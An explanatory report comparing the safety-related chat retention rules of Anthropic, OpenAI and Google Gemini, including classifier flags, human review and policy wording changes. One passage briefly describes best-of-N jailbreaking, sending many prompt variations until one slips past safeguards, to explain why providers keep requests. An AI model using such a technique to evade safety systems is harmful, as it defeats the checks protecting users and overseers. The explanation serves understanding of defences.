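# How long chatbot providers keep conversations flagged for safety

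## What has to be known before a retention period can be read

Chatbot providers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) store what users type and what the chatbots answer. A retention period is the longest time a provider says it will keep a given type of data. When a user deletes an ordinary consumer chat, the provider normally clears it from its own storage within weeks. However, all three companies have a safety exception, a clause that lets them keep deleted data to deal with abuse, security or harm. Chats kept under this exception can stay in storage for years, and most of the events that put them there happen out of the user's sight.

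### From the prompt to the last copy

Suppose a crime novelist asks a chatbot which poisonings a Victorian doctor would have mistaken for natural deaths. The provider stores her prompt and the reply, and she sees the exchange in a sidebar, which is her visible history. Clearing that history is a separate step from back-end deletion, the removal of the text from the provider's own storage. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account view at once and is permanently deleted later on a schedule, unless security or legal obligations require OpenAI to keep it. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long it is kept, and a file that the novelist saved separately remains after she deletes the chat she used it in. Temporary chats stay out of the history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for a while for safety purposes.

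Classifiers, automated systems that estimate whether a text breaks a given rule, run during the conversation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers as versions of Claude that are either prompted or fine-tuned (trained further) for the job. Several can run at once, each on a different kind of harm. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI checks prompts, replies and uploads, and its tools include an internal version of the moderation system it offers to outside developers.

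A classifier produces a classification score. If the score is high enough, the system sets a flag, which marks the conversation as possibly breaking the provider's rules. Detection can also affect the chat immediately. Anthropic may add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the answer altogether. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and may prevent the user from sharing the chat.

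A provider may flag a conversation some time after it takes place, or because of a pattern across several messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a page for business customers who previously had an arrangement under which Anthropic stored nothing, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each variation may look like just an odd question. The provider can find the pattern only if it has kept the earlier requests, so it has to store some requests before it has any reason to suspect them.

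Next may come human review, in which the provider's staff or contractors read the conversation. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that trained reviewers look at the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. Anthropic's employees cannot open chats by default, but designated members of its trust and safety team may do so when needed to enforce the usage policy. At this stage, a reviewer might see from the chapter headings that the novelist is writing a book.

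Some human review starts without a flag. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* lists improving the models alongside safety among the reasons for human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI pays contractors to do such review. A chat that a person has read therefore did not necessarily look dangerous, which matters because some retention rules depend only on whether a person has read the chat.

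A few cases lead to a ban on the account or a call to the police. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes one in which Anthropic's system flagged a Florida woman's Claude conversations for human review, the company contacted the police, and she faced criminal charges. A ban does not automatically delete anything. Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their accounts or export their data, with some restrictions on the export. Bans can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists about 1,000 overturned on appeal in the first half of 2025. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse the enforcement action when an appeal succeeds, but it does not say there what happens to the stored copy.

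Back-end deletion is the last step, after the applicable period has run out. A court can suspend it with a preservation order, which requires the provider to keep data it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had to explain such an order to its users during its dispute with The New York Times.

### How a score becomes a flag

OpenAI's public guide for developers who use its moderation models describes how flagging works, though ChatGPT's internal version may have other settings. For each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes or no. The result is yes if the score reaches a set threshold.

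Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider sets its threshold for violence at 0.80. A question about a sprained ankle scores 0.10, the novelist's poisoning scene 0.74, and a threat against a neighbour 0.93, so the provider flags only the threat. It then misses a real case and lowers the threshold to 0.70, which means it also flags the poisoning scene. If its policy ties longer storage to flags, it now keeps the same scene for years instead of weeks.

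OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. The violence category covers *depictions* of death, violence or injury, so the guide's own example, a single frame from a war film, correctly scores above 0.8 even though nobody has done anything wrong. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the chatbot is declining to help with. The 0.93 above therefore does not mean a 93 percent chance that the user intends harm. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

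A lower threshold catches more threats but also wrongly flags more harmless users, such as novelists. How many more depends heavily on how rare real abuse is. Outsiders may not know where the threshold is set. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asked the company to publish its flag threshold with each result. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and warns developers that rules based on them may need recalibration. A score of 0.74 may not mean the same thing under a later model, which makes it hard to compare scores stored over several years.

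A flag is therefore only a suspicion. OpenAI gives much the same reason for having people review flagged chats, saying that automated systems can pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Microsoft's description of abuse monitoring for a business product, the Azure OpenAI Service, says that employees who review flagged content "either confirm or correct" the classification. There is no finding until a step like that has taken place. But a retention rule can apply to the suspicion, and then the provider may keep the novelist's chapter on the same terms as the threat against the neighbour, unless it also has a rule for releasing chats that reviewers clear.

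### Safety, training and the user's own history

A provider can have several reasons to keep the same text, each with its own retention period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives four periods that can apply to one conversation. When a user deletes a chat, it leaves her history immediately and the back-end storage within 30 days. If she has allowed Anthropic to train models on her chats, the company may also keep de-identified data, which it has unlinked from any account or named person, for up to five years. If automated systems flag the chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A user who remembers only the 30-day figure may therefore greatly underestimate how long Anthropic keeps data from her chat.

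Turning off training does not stop safety retention, though people often assume it does. According to Tom's Guide, the training setting usually affects how a company uses conversations, but not necessarily how long it stores them or whether staff can open them for safety reasons.

The training setting also does not cover all training. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the user's permission and a flag for safety review as separate items among the situations in which Anthropic may use a chat to improve its models. Even if a user has refused training, Anthropic may therefore use their flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds safety research to the possible uses of flagged chats.

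### Five questions to put to a policy

The reader first has to find the document that covers the product. Business products have different rules because the company that buys the service decides what the data is for. Data protection law calls that company the "controller" and calls the provider, which handles the data on the company's behalf under a contract, the "processor". Private subscribers have no such contract, so paid consumer plans such as ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro stay under the consumer rules.

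Even the consumer rules are seldom all in one document. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and six of those documents covered OpenAI alone. The paper's text reports that all six developers appear to keep *some* chat data indefinitely, but its summary table marks Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as not keeping chat data indefinitely. Both can be true if the table describes chats in general and the text describes exceptions, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled. Five questions clear up most of this confusion.

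1. *What is the trigger?* The trigger is the event that moves a conversation from the ordinary period to a longer one. At Anthropic it is an automated flag. In Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) it is human review, whether the reviewer was checking the quality of an answer or looking for abuse. In OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) the example is a ban on specific content or on the account. Suppose a classifier flags the novelist's scene and nobody ever reads it: of these three triggers, she has met only Anthropic's. (OpenAI offers the ban as an instance and not as a complete list, so she shouldn't lean on this too hard.)

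2. *What does the provider keep?* It may be the text, the score, data about the account, or some mixture. Google keeps related data such as language, device type and location information along with the reviewed chat. Where text and scores have separate limits, as at Anthropic, a score can outlast the words it describes, and from then on nobody can check the one against the other.

3. *When does the clock start?* Imagine a limit of two years, a chat from January 2026, a flag in June and a deletion by the user in December. The limit runs out in January 2028 if the clock starts with the chat, in June 2028 if it starts with the flag, and in December 2028 if it starts with the deletion. Anthropic's page on storage names no starting point for flagged chats.

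4. *Is the figure a ceiling?* "Up to" allows a provider to delete the data after a week and commits it to nothing earlier than the limit. Then there are the exits. Anthropic adds that it may in all cases keep chats as the law requires, to resolve disputes, or as necessary to combat violations of its policy, and the last of these could stretch a long way. OpenAI's European policy has no figure for banned content at all. It lists factors that the company weighs, such as the purpose, the sensitivity of the information and the risk of harm from unauthorized use, and from those a user cannot work out a date.

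5. *Does the data still have a link to the account?* Google disconnects chats from the account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and gives the missing link as the reason why a user who deletes her activity does not delete those copies. The step that shields her from a curious contractor also takes away her means of removing the text. The shield is thinner than it sounds, too. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, and who managed to identify at least one person from the chat data. If the novelist pasted in a chapter with her name on the title page, cutting the link to her account would not hide who wrote it. For enforcement, on the other hand, a provider needs the link, since it cannot warn or ban a user it cannot trace. It seems safest to assume that a copy held for that purpose still points to its author unless the policy says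 otherwise.

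## Anthropic: two years for flagged chats and seven for scores

Anthropic publishes a two-year limit for the text of a flagged chat and a seven-year limit for the scores that its classifiers gave it. Neither figure is in its *Privacy Policy*. In the version effective January 12, 2026, the company commits only to keeping personal data "for as long as reasonably necessary" and refers readers to its privacy center for details. The figures are in a help article there, *How long do you store my data?*, so answering the five questions for Anthropic requires reading both documents, which don't always match.

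### What the consumer rule covers

On the Free, Pro and Max plans, Anthropic applies the two-year and seven-year limits when its "automated trust and safety systems" flag a chat or coding session as violating its Usage Policy. Read strictly, the rule excludes a chat that an employee judged abusive during an investigation but no automated system flagged. Anthropic could keep such a chat only under the open-ended clause that follows the two limits.

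The privacy policy describes flags more loosely than the help article. In January 2026 it covered content that Anthropic's systems flag "for potentially violating our Usage Policy". ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them, compared that version with the one effective July 8, 2026, which covers content flagged "for harmful content or for potentially violating our policies". This sentence is about using flagged text for training, not how long Anthropic stores it. It's unclear from the two documents whether a chat flagged as harmful, but not as a violation, stays on the ordinary 30-day schedule or whether Anthropic treats all flags alike. If it treats them alike, the help article describes the trigger too narrowly.

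Under the July 2026 policy, the two-year limit applies to a user's inputs, which include uploaded files and anything Claude retrieves from a connected service. If the novelist links her mailbox and asks Claude to find her editor's notes on the poisoning chapter, those emails become part of her inputs. A flag on that chat could then keep the editor's emails in storage for two years, even if the editor has never used Claude.

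The open-ended clause for legal duties, disputes and enforcement begins "In all cases", so it also covers chats that no system flagged. Two years is best read as the normal maximum for flagged text, since this clause sets no absolute limit.

Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID before training its safety classifiers and internal generative models on it, but may then re-identify the text to enforce its rules against the person responsible. This arrangement dates back at least to the version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) effective May 13 of that year. The July 2026 version added the Terms of Service to the rules that can justify re-identification. It also added a promise not to re-identify de-identified data "except as permitted by law", but that does little for the author of a flagged chat, because the same section expressly reserves the right to identify that person.

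### Feedback, training and incognito chats

Anthropic can keep a conversation longer when a user clicks the thumbs-down button than when the chat is flagged. It holds data associated with feedback for five years, and under the July 2026 policy it may store the entire related conversation as part of that feedback. Suppose Claude refuses the novelist's question about arsenic, no classifier flags the chat, and she clicks thumbs-down on the refusal. If she then deletes the chat, Anthropic may keep it for five years instead of removing it from storage within 30 days.

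The other five-year period, for de-identified training data, depends on the user's permission, not on a flag, and applies only to chats that she starts or resumes after giving it. If she deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. A conversation can fall under both the training and flagging rules, for example, if the novelist allowed training in March and wrote the flagged scene in April. The two periods then run independently.

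Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) made the company's retention periods easy to confuse. It told users that anyone who refused training would "continue with our existing 30-day data retention period", which was accurate only for unflagged chats on which the user gave no feedback. Business Insider's *Anthropic will start training its AI on your chats* likewise described the old rule as 30 days, although a two-year limit had applied to flagged chats for well over a year.

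Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, its version of temporary chats, even when the user has allowed training on all other chats. The consumer help article mentions no exemption for them from the rule on flags, which applies to "your chat or session". For business customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states the exception explicitly: Anthropic automatically deletes incognito chats within 30 days "unless flagged as a Usage Policy violation". Anthropic is unlikely to treat consumers more favorably than paying organizations, so it probably also keeps flagged incognito chats from personal accounts for up to two years.

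Anthropic added that explicit exception to the business page between November 7, 2025, and June 8, 2026. In the November copy, Anthropic instead wrote that it kept incognito chats according to each organization's own retention settings.

### How the figures have changed since 2023

In 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's response included *Data input controls and audit*, which contains the earliest of these figures. Anthropic kept flagged consumer chats for up to two years and flagged commercial chats for 90 days. It kept classification scores for seven years on all products, and feedback for ten.

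The page is undated, and Anthropic may have edited it after the government's request. It most likely predates May 2024, because it refers to "Rights and Choices" as section 5 of the privacy policy, and that is section 4 in the policy effective May 13, 2024, and in later versions.

The next source is an old support page, also undated, that probably dates from May or early June 2024. In it, Anthropic calls its rules the Acceptable Use Policy and puts "Rights and Choices" in section 4. Both details fit the privacy policy of May 13, 2024 but not its successor, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 5 and already uses the name "Usage Policy".

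| Wording | Flagged consumer text | Flagged commercial text | Scores | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the UK, probably before May 2024 | 2 years at most | 90 days | 7 years, all products | 10 years |
| Support page, about May 2024 | 2 years at most | No figure; longer than 28 days where enforcement requires it | 7 years, all products | 10 years |
| Copies of October 22 (consumer) and November 7, 2025 (commercial) | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years, flagged chats | 5 years |
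| Copies of June 8 (commercial) and July 10, 2026 (consumer) | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years, flagged chats | 5 years |

Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged consumer chats has not changed. Ordinary consumer chats used to be deleted automatically from the back end within 90 days by default. In mid-2024 Anthropic shortened this to 30 days, as *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* announced. The privacy policy of June 5, 2024 also commits the company to clearing deleted chats from its back end within 30 days, which the May version did not.

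For commercial customers the limit on flagged text rose about eightfold, in two steps. The 90-day figure had gone by about May 2024, when Anthropic reserved the right to keep data longer for enforcement without naming a period. The two-year figure then arrived at some point before November 7, 2025. A company that had read the reply to the British government and planned around 90 days would have been badly out of date. (Since June 2026 there is also a separate rule under which Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, flagged or not.)

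The change to the scores matters most to ordinary users. Under the early wording, Anthropic kept scores for seven years "for all products", with no mention of a flag. Taken literally, that included the near-zero score of a question about a sprained ankle. Between May 2024 and October 22, 2025, Anthropic limited the seven years to flagged chats and put "up to" in front of the figure. The revision may have ended a practice of storing everyone's scores, or it may have corrected a sentence that was always too broad. Anthropic has not said which, though the answer matters a good deal to anyone who used Claude in 2023.

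Only the change to feedback retention has a firm date. Anthropic first scheduled the cut from ten years to five for September 28, 2025, together with the new training rules, then moved the effective date to October 8.

Anthropic also made smaller edits to the consumer article between October 2025 and July 2026. It changed "trust and safety classifiers" to "automated trust and safety systems", which could include detection methods other than classifiers, such as a rule that looks for patterns across an account. It added resolving disputes to the reasons for keeping chats beyond the stated limits. As of June 2026, the business page still used the term "classifiers" and did not list disputes.

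A user who followed Anthropic's notices would have missed most of this. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarizes the policy's revisions from December 2024 to July 2026, including the five-year periods for training and feedback, but doesn't mention the two-year and seven-year limits. If Anthropic changed the rule on scores before December 2024, the summary starts too late to show it. The more general reason is that the figures are in help articles. Anthropic promises to notify users of material changes to the privacy policy, "as appropriate", but that promise doesn't clearly cover articles the policy only links to.

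### The policy of September 2026

Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on September 10, 2026. ConductAtlas detected the revision two days later, and its *Change record* (2026) reports eleven added sentences and two modified ones. According to ConductAtlas' summary, which a language model wrote and no person checked, the revision changed the effective date and greatly lengthened the section for residents of South Korea.

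The other retention periods in that section concern identity checks. Anthropic keeps a Korean user's name, birth date, sex, a code that distinguishes nationals from foreigners, and an identifier for detecting duplicates until the user deletes the account. It also sends personal data to Persona, an American company that helps it detect fraud and abuse, to be kept for three years. Korean users can ask Anthropic not to transfer their data abroad, but Anthropic warns that this may limit the service.

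The summary mentions no new limit for flagged chats. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, the general sentence on retention did not change in July either. Unless the summary omits something, Anthropic still states the two-year and seven-year periods only in its help articles.

### What the wording leaves open

Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear how much of a conversation is kept for two years when one prompt is flagged. If the novelist has worked on her book in a single chat for months and one prompt out of two hundred sets off a classifier, Anthropic might keep only that exchange or the whole draft. The 2024 wording referred to "a prompt" that classifiers flag. The current wording refers to "your chat or session", which suggests that the whole conversation is kept longer, but Anthropic says only that it keeps "inputs and outputs", without saying which ones. The policy is clearer about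 feedback, where it refers to "the entire related conversation". The broad reading is probably closer to what happens with flagged chats too, since a reviewer can hardly judge a poisoning scene without the chapters around it, and it is the safer one for users to assume.

Anthropic doesn't say when the retention period for flags starts, although it gives a starting point for its other deadlines. For developers who use its API (the interface through which other software calls Claude), the 30 days run from when the data is received or generated. For consumers, they run from when the chat is deleted. The omission matters more in a long conversation, which a classifier may flag twice, ten months apart. Anthropic doesn't say whether the second flag restarts the period for the whole conversation or whether each flagged passage has its own.

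Anthropic has never described what a stored score consists of. It could be a bare number that nobody can connect to a person, which would be nearly harmless but also nearly useless for enforcement. It could also be a record with an account ID, a date, a category such as self-harm or weapons, and the version of the classifier that produced it. Such a record would reveal something sensitive about a person even without the chat. The promise to separate flagged material from the user's ID covers inputs and outputs but not scores. If both retention periods start together, the record could outlast the text by up to five years, during which nobody could check a mistaken "weapons" label against the conversation.

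The rule still applies if a reviewer reads the scene, recognizes it as fiction and dismisses the flag, because its only condition is that an automated system flagged the chat. Anthropic may delete a cleared chat early, but it has not committed to doing so. The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure counts accounts rather than flagged chats, and it may include bans for using Claude from unsupported regions. It does suggest that the company enforces its rules on a scale where even a small rate of mistaken flags would affect many harmless conversations.

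Anthropic now gives no retention period for the scores assigned to chats that were never flagged. Since scoring comes before flagging, these scores must exist at least briefly, and they probably far outnumber the scores of flagged chats. They may be deleted with the chat, but the 30-day promise covers the "conversation", and it is unclear whether that includes the scores. If it doesn't, only the general standard of reasonable necessity applies.

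### Why two, and why seven?

Anthropic appears never to have explained either figure. In its reply to the British government, it listed what it considers when it sets retention periods: the nature of the data and the activities involved, when and for how long the person used the service, and the company's legitimate interests and legal obligations. These criteria are too general to explain why scores are kept five years longer than text, or why flagged commercial chats were once kept for only 90 days.

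Anthropic did explain the five-year training period. Its 2025 announcement said that longer retention would support model development and safety improvements, and a spokesperson pointed Business Insider to a passage saying that it also helps Anthropic improve the classifiers that identify misuse. But if better classifiers take five years of ordinary chats, it is unclear why two years are enough for flagged ones, which are presumably more instructive. Improving classifiers also doesn't explain keeping scores for seven years, since for most of that time Anthropic may no longer have the text that a classifier would need to learn from.

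## OpenAI: a safety exception without a stated period

OpenAI promises to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps the conversation for safety, security or legal reasons. Its consumer privacy policies give no time limit for keeping conversations for safety or security reasons. Anthropic's rules let the novelist estimate the latest date by which a flagged chapter would be deleted. For OpenAI, she has to answer most of the five questions from a few sentences of policy, and she can't answer some of them.

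### The ordinary 30 days

The 30 days start when the user deletes the chat. Until then, according to OpenAI, a regular chat on a personal account stays saved with no time limit. The safety exception therefore matters only if the novelist deletes a flagged chat, and then only after about a month.

If a user allows training, OpenAI may already have de-identified a copy of her conversation, and the 30-day promise doesn't cover that copy. In its Europe policy of August 24, 2026, OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. Anthropic's rule is less strict, since Anthropic may re-identify flagged text for enforcement.

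OpenAI's documents differ slightly on temporary chats. According to the help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The page lists no exception. Under the Europe policy, OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for safety or legal reasons. It is safer to rely on the policy. If a user saves a temporary chat, the limit no longer applies because the chat becomes a regular one.

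According to the same help page, ChatGPT may draw on earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations to respond more safely, even when the user has turned off memory and personalization. To do this, OpenAI has to keep the earlier chats or some extract from them. The page doesn't specify how long OpenAI keeps such an extract, or whether it deletes the extract when the user deletes the original chat.

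OpenAI also words the exception differently across documents. Its help page about retention refers to chats that the company "must retain" longer for security or legal obligations, which sounds like a duty, while its privacy policy gives the company a choice.

### The clause on bans

In its Europe policy of June 4, 2026, OpenAI reserves the right to keep data after deletion to meet legal requirements, address fraud and abuse, maintain security, and keep financial records. The first example is that if OpenAI bans "specific Content, or your account" for breaking its usage policies, it "may retain that data for to protect our services" from fraud, abuse or other violations.

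The stray "for" is more likely a typing mistake than a sign that a retention period was left out. OpenAI's *Korea Consent Form Information* has the same clause without the extra word, and it gives no retention period either.

Unlike the ban clause, the next example in the list has an end point. If OpenAI receives a subpoena, it may keep the data for as long as the legal obligation lasts, and the same would apply to a preservation order like the one in the New York Times case. A lawyer can find out when such an obligation ends. The ban clause gives only a purpose, protecting OpenAI's services from abuse, which OpenAI will want to do for as long as it runs them.

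It's also unclear how much "that data" takes in. It might mean only the chat behind the ban. But if OpenAI bans a whole account, the natural reading is everything in the account, which for the novelist could include years of recipes and tax questions that no classifier ever flagged. A table of legal grounds in the June policy leans the same way. It lists retaining information about accounts that violate policies as one way of preventing misuse, and the types of data for that purpose range from account details and chat content to logs and device information. (OpenAI adds that the types depend on the activity, so this isn't proof that it keeps all of them after every ban.)

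OpenAI promises to remove a user's phone number from its system 30 days after they permanently delete their account, but this promise does not extend to accounts it disabled for a violation. The exception is probably meant to let OpenAI stop banned people from signing up again with the same number, which doesn't require keeping their conversations.

The meaning of banning "specific Content" is less clear. It might include blocking a reply or stopping a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured) from reaching other people. Whether it includes blocking matters because blocking is a typical response, whereas OpenAI reserves account bans for "egregious behavior".

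Instead of a period, the policy has a list of factors that OpenAI considers when it sets one:

- why it is using the data, for instance to run the service
- how much information there is, of what kind, and how sensitive it is
- the harm that could follow if someone used or disclosed it without permission
- what the law requires of the company

These factors can conflict. A conversation about self-harm is highly sensitive and would do real damage if leaked, which is a reason to delete it early, but it may also be the kind a safety team most wants to keep. OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs the factors, and because it introduces them with "such as", there may be others. The list doesn't include the seriousness of the violation or the outcome of a human review, although OpenAI could consider both under its purpose for processing the data.

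### Flags that don't lead to a ban

The exception could affect more than the few people who are banned. A ban is only an example, and the general grounds of abuse and security are wide enough to cover a chat that is waiting for review, or one that a reviewer found suspicious but not bad enough to act on.

OpenAI finds such chats using classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. People can also report a chat that a user has shared with them. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice that it is running an additional safety check, and OpenAI tells users that the notice alone does not mean it has found a violation. The consumer policies give no separate retention period for chats detected, reported, or checked in these ways.

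Suppose a classifier flags the novelist's poisoning scene, a reviewer dismisses the flag, and the novelist deletes the chat. OpenAI may remove it within 30 days like any other chat, and this is perhaps the most likely outcome, since the reviewer found nothing wrong. But the policy would also let OpenAI keep the scene if it saw a security reason to, and the novelist couldn't tell which had happened.

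The June policy doesn't list classification scores among the data that OpenAI collects, so it states no retention period for them, whereas Anthropic states seven years for its scores. In 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their complaint cites flags and scores for individual messages in his chats, which gives some idea of what such records could look like.

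If OpenAI logged those scores during the conversations, it was keeping a safety record of each message. If someone ran the messages through a moderation model afterwards, the scores show only how that model rates the text, not what OpenAI had stored. Anyone with the text could in principle do this, since OpenAI offers moderation models to outside developers. Only OpenAI's own logs could settle which happened, so the complaint is weak evidence about how long the company keeps scores.

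### Other regions, same gap

OpenAI has separate consumer policies for Europe, the United States, South Korea and the rest of the world. A regional version could have included the missing retention period, as Anthropic's section for South Korea does for identity checks.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, has the same ban clause, factors and stray "for". So does the European version of August 24. ConductAtlas records the same 30-day promise and reference to longer retention in the policy for the rest of the world. OpenAI revised that policy again on September 2, but the revision changed only the form of two web links, according to the tracking site Too Long Didn't Read.

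The Korean documents have changed more. The April 1, 2026 version of OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) listed the four factors and said OpenAI would keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but it had no ban clause. The current version adds the ban clause, the 30-day rule for deleted chats, and an explicit statement that OpenAI monitors content to prevent misuse. It gives Korean users more of the reasons for keeping their chats, but still no maximum period.

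The consent form for Korean users has a heading called "Period of retention and use", but under it OpenAI repeats its general wording without specifying a period. Users must consent to this to register fully. OpenAI also refers Korean residents to a separate addendum, so the policy and the form don't contain all of its terms for them.

### Operator's 90 days

OpenAI has published a longer retention period for safety at least once. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser for tasks such as booking trips, as a research preview for Pro subscribers. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Data Retention Policy* (2025), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI could keep Operator's conversations and screenshots for up to 90 days, even if the user had deleted them. The limit for ChatGPT was 30 days.

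A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the extra time would let OpenAI's teams study how the agent might be abused and address those risks. This makes sense for a new kind of product. An agent with a browser can carry out part of a fraud that a chatbot could only describe, and in January 2025 OpenAI had little experience of how people would try to misuse such an agent.

The report doesn't mention a flag as a condition, so the 90 days apparently applied to harmless users as well. The period also covered the screenshots Operator took to find buttons and complete forms. Operator stopped taking them only when the user took over for a step such as entering a password. If the novelist had sent it to book a hotel, OpenAI could have kept screenshots showing her travel dates for 90 days after she deleted the task.

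The consumer policies of 2026 set no separate period for agents. As written, the 30-day rule and its open-ended exception now cover an agent's conversations too, though the policies don't mention the screenshots an agent may take. OpenAI is more specific about workplaces in the listing for ChatGPT Agents in Slack's app directory, where it promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. The 90-day figure in the same listing is the shortest retention period that a workspace's administrators can set, not a limit on how long OpenAI keeps conversations after deletion.

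### The business terms of May 2026

OpenAI's retention exception used to be narrower for business customers than for consumers. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI promised to remove deleted or unsaved conversations within 30 days unless the law required otherwise. In May 2026 it added a second exception, quoted in The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats*, which lets it keep conversations longer if this "is reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". The same revision let workspace administrators view, export and delete employees' chats.

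ConductAtlas (2026) dates the change to between May 22 and May 28. Customers could easily have missed it, because in July the page still carried the date January 8, 2026, as another ConductAtlas comparison shows.

The change probably doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's business products, although reports make it sound as if it did. ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline* quotes a clause for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers that still allows longer retention only where the law requires it. ConductAtlas captured this clause in July, but the document has the same digital fingerprint as the May 28 version, so the clause and the new exception were on the page at the same time. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* has a clause for the API with the same limit. The only other product on OpenAI's page on enterprise privacy (2026) is ChatGPT Business, so the new exception most likely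 applies to it.

| Product | Ordinary limit | Stated grounds for keeping data longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | 30 days after deletion | Law, fraud and abuse, security, financial records |
| Operator, January 2025 | Up to 90 days after deletion | None reported |
| ChatGPT Business (probably), since May 2026 | 30 days after deletion | Law, or protecting OpenAI's services or a third party from harm |
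| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers, July 2026 | 30 days after deletion | Law |
| API, July 2026 | 30 days | Law |
| ChatGPT Agents in Slack | 30 days after deletion | Law |

The new ground is broad because it covers harm to "any third party". An employee's threat against a neighbor could fall under it even if the threat did nothing to OpenAI's own systems. But retention must be "reasonably necessary", and a customer's lawyer can argue about whether it is. The consumer ban clause has no such phrase and, like the new ground, sets no maximum period, so users have to rely on the policy's general promise to keep data only as long as OpenAI needs it.

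### Is it better to have no figure?

There is a decent case for leaving the period open. A mistaken flag and a fraud ring that keeps returning under new names call for different treatment. Without a fixed period, a company can delete the mistakenly flagged conversation within weeks and keep the fraud ring's conversations for many years. A single period, like Anthropic's two years, has to cover both. OpenAI's rule at least doesn't set a long default for everyone a classifier flags.

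Appeals are another reason to keep flagged conversations for a while. OpenAI lets users ask for a review when they think it closed their account by mistake, and a reviewer can hardly reverse a ban fairly if the conversation behind it is gone. But this is a reason to keep the conversation until the appeal is over, not indefinitely.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company uses its flexibility in this way. OpenAI decides what it needs the data for, how to weigh the factors and when the need has ended. There is no date after which a user could show that OpenAI had kept her chat too long. The missing deadline probably also affects what happens inside the company, because without one nobody has to delete a record or find a reason to keep it, and it can stay in storage just because nobody has reviewed it.

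OpenAI could publish a maximum and still keep most of its flexibility. It could promise to delete flagged chats within, say, two years, delete those flagged by mistake much sooner, and name the cases, such as an open investigation, in which it would keep chats longer. Operator's 90-day period is some evidence that the company can set a fixed period for keeping data for safety. However, that period covered routine data from all of Operator's users, while bans concern difficult cases, where the time needed varies much more. That seems a good reason to allow extensions, but not to go without an ordinary limit.

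Even with a published limit of two years, Anthropic can keep conversations longer under an open-ended clause, so the two companies may differ less in what they keep than in what a user can ask of them. If Anthropic still had the novelist's chapter in the third year, she could point to the normal limit and ask which exception applied. With OpenAI, she would have to argue that the company no longer needs the chapter, without knowing why it thinks it does. OpenAI relies partly on its "legitimate interests" to hold data for preventing abuse, and it recognizes European users' right to object to processing on that ground.

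## Google Gemini: three years for chats that people have reviewed

Google may keep a Gemini chat for up to three years once a human reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes it. This applies whether the reviewer was investigating a threat or only checking whether Gemini gave a good answer. Anthropic's longer retention period depends on an automated flag instead. Google could therefore keep a harmless question about train times for up to three years if a reviewer happened to read it, while Anthropic would keep it for its ordinary period.

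The rules are in the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, a help page that contains the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice and a list of questions and answers. Google updated the Hub on October 26, 2026, and the Notice on October 13. The rules on retention, review and the account link are the same as in the August 10 version. They apply to people who are signed in, while Google's general privacy policy covers people who aren't. Work and school accounts may have different terms.

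### Eighteen months or 72 hours

While the Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves chats to the user's account and deletes them after 18 months by default, whereas OpenAI saves a regular chat until the user deletes it. Users can change Google's period to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion, and they can delete a chat themselves at any time. In 2025, Keep Activity was called Gemini Apps Activity and was on by default for adults.

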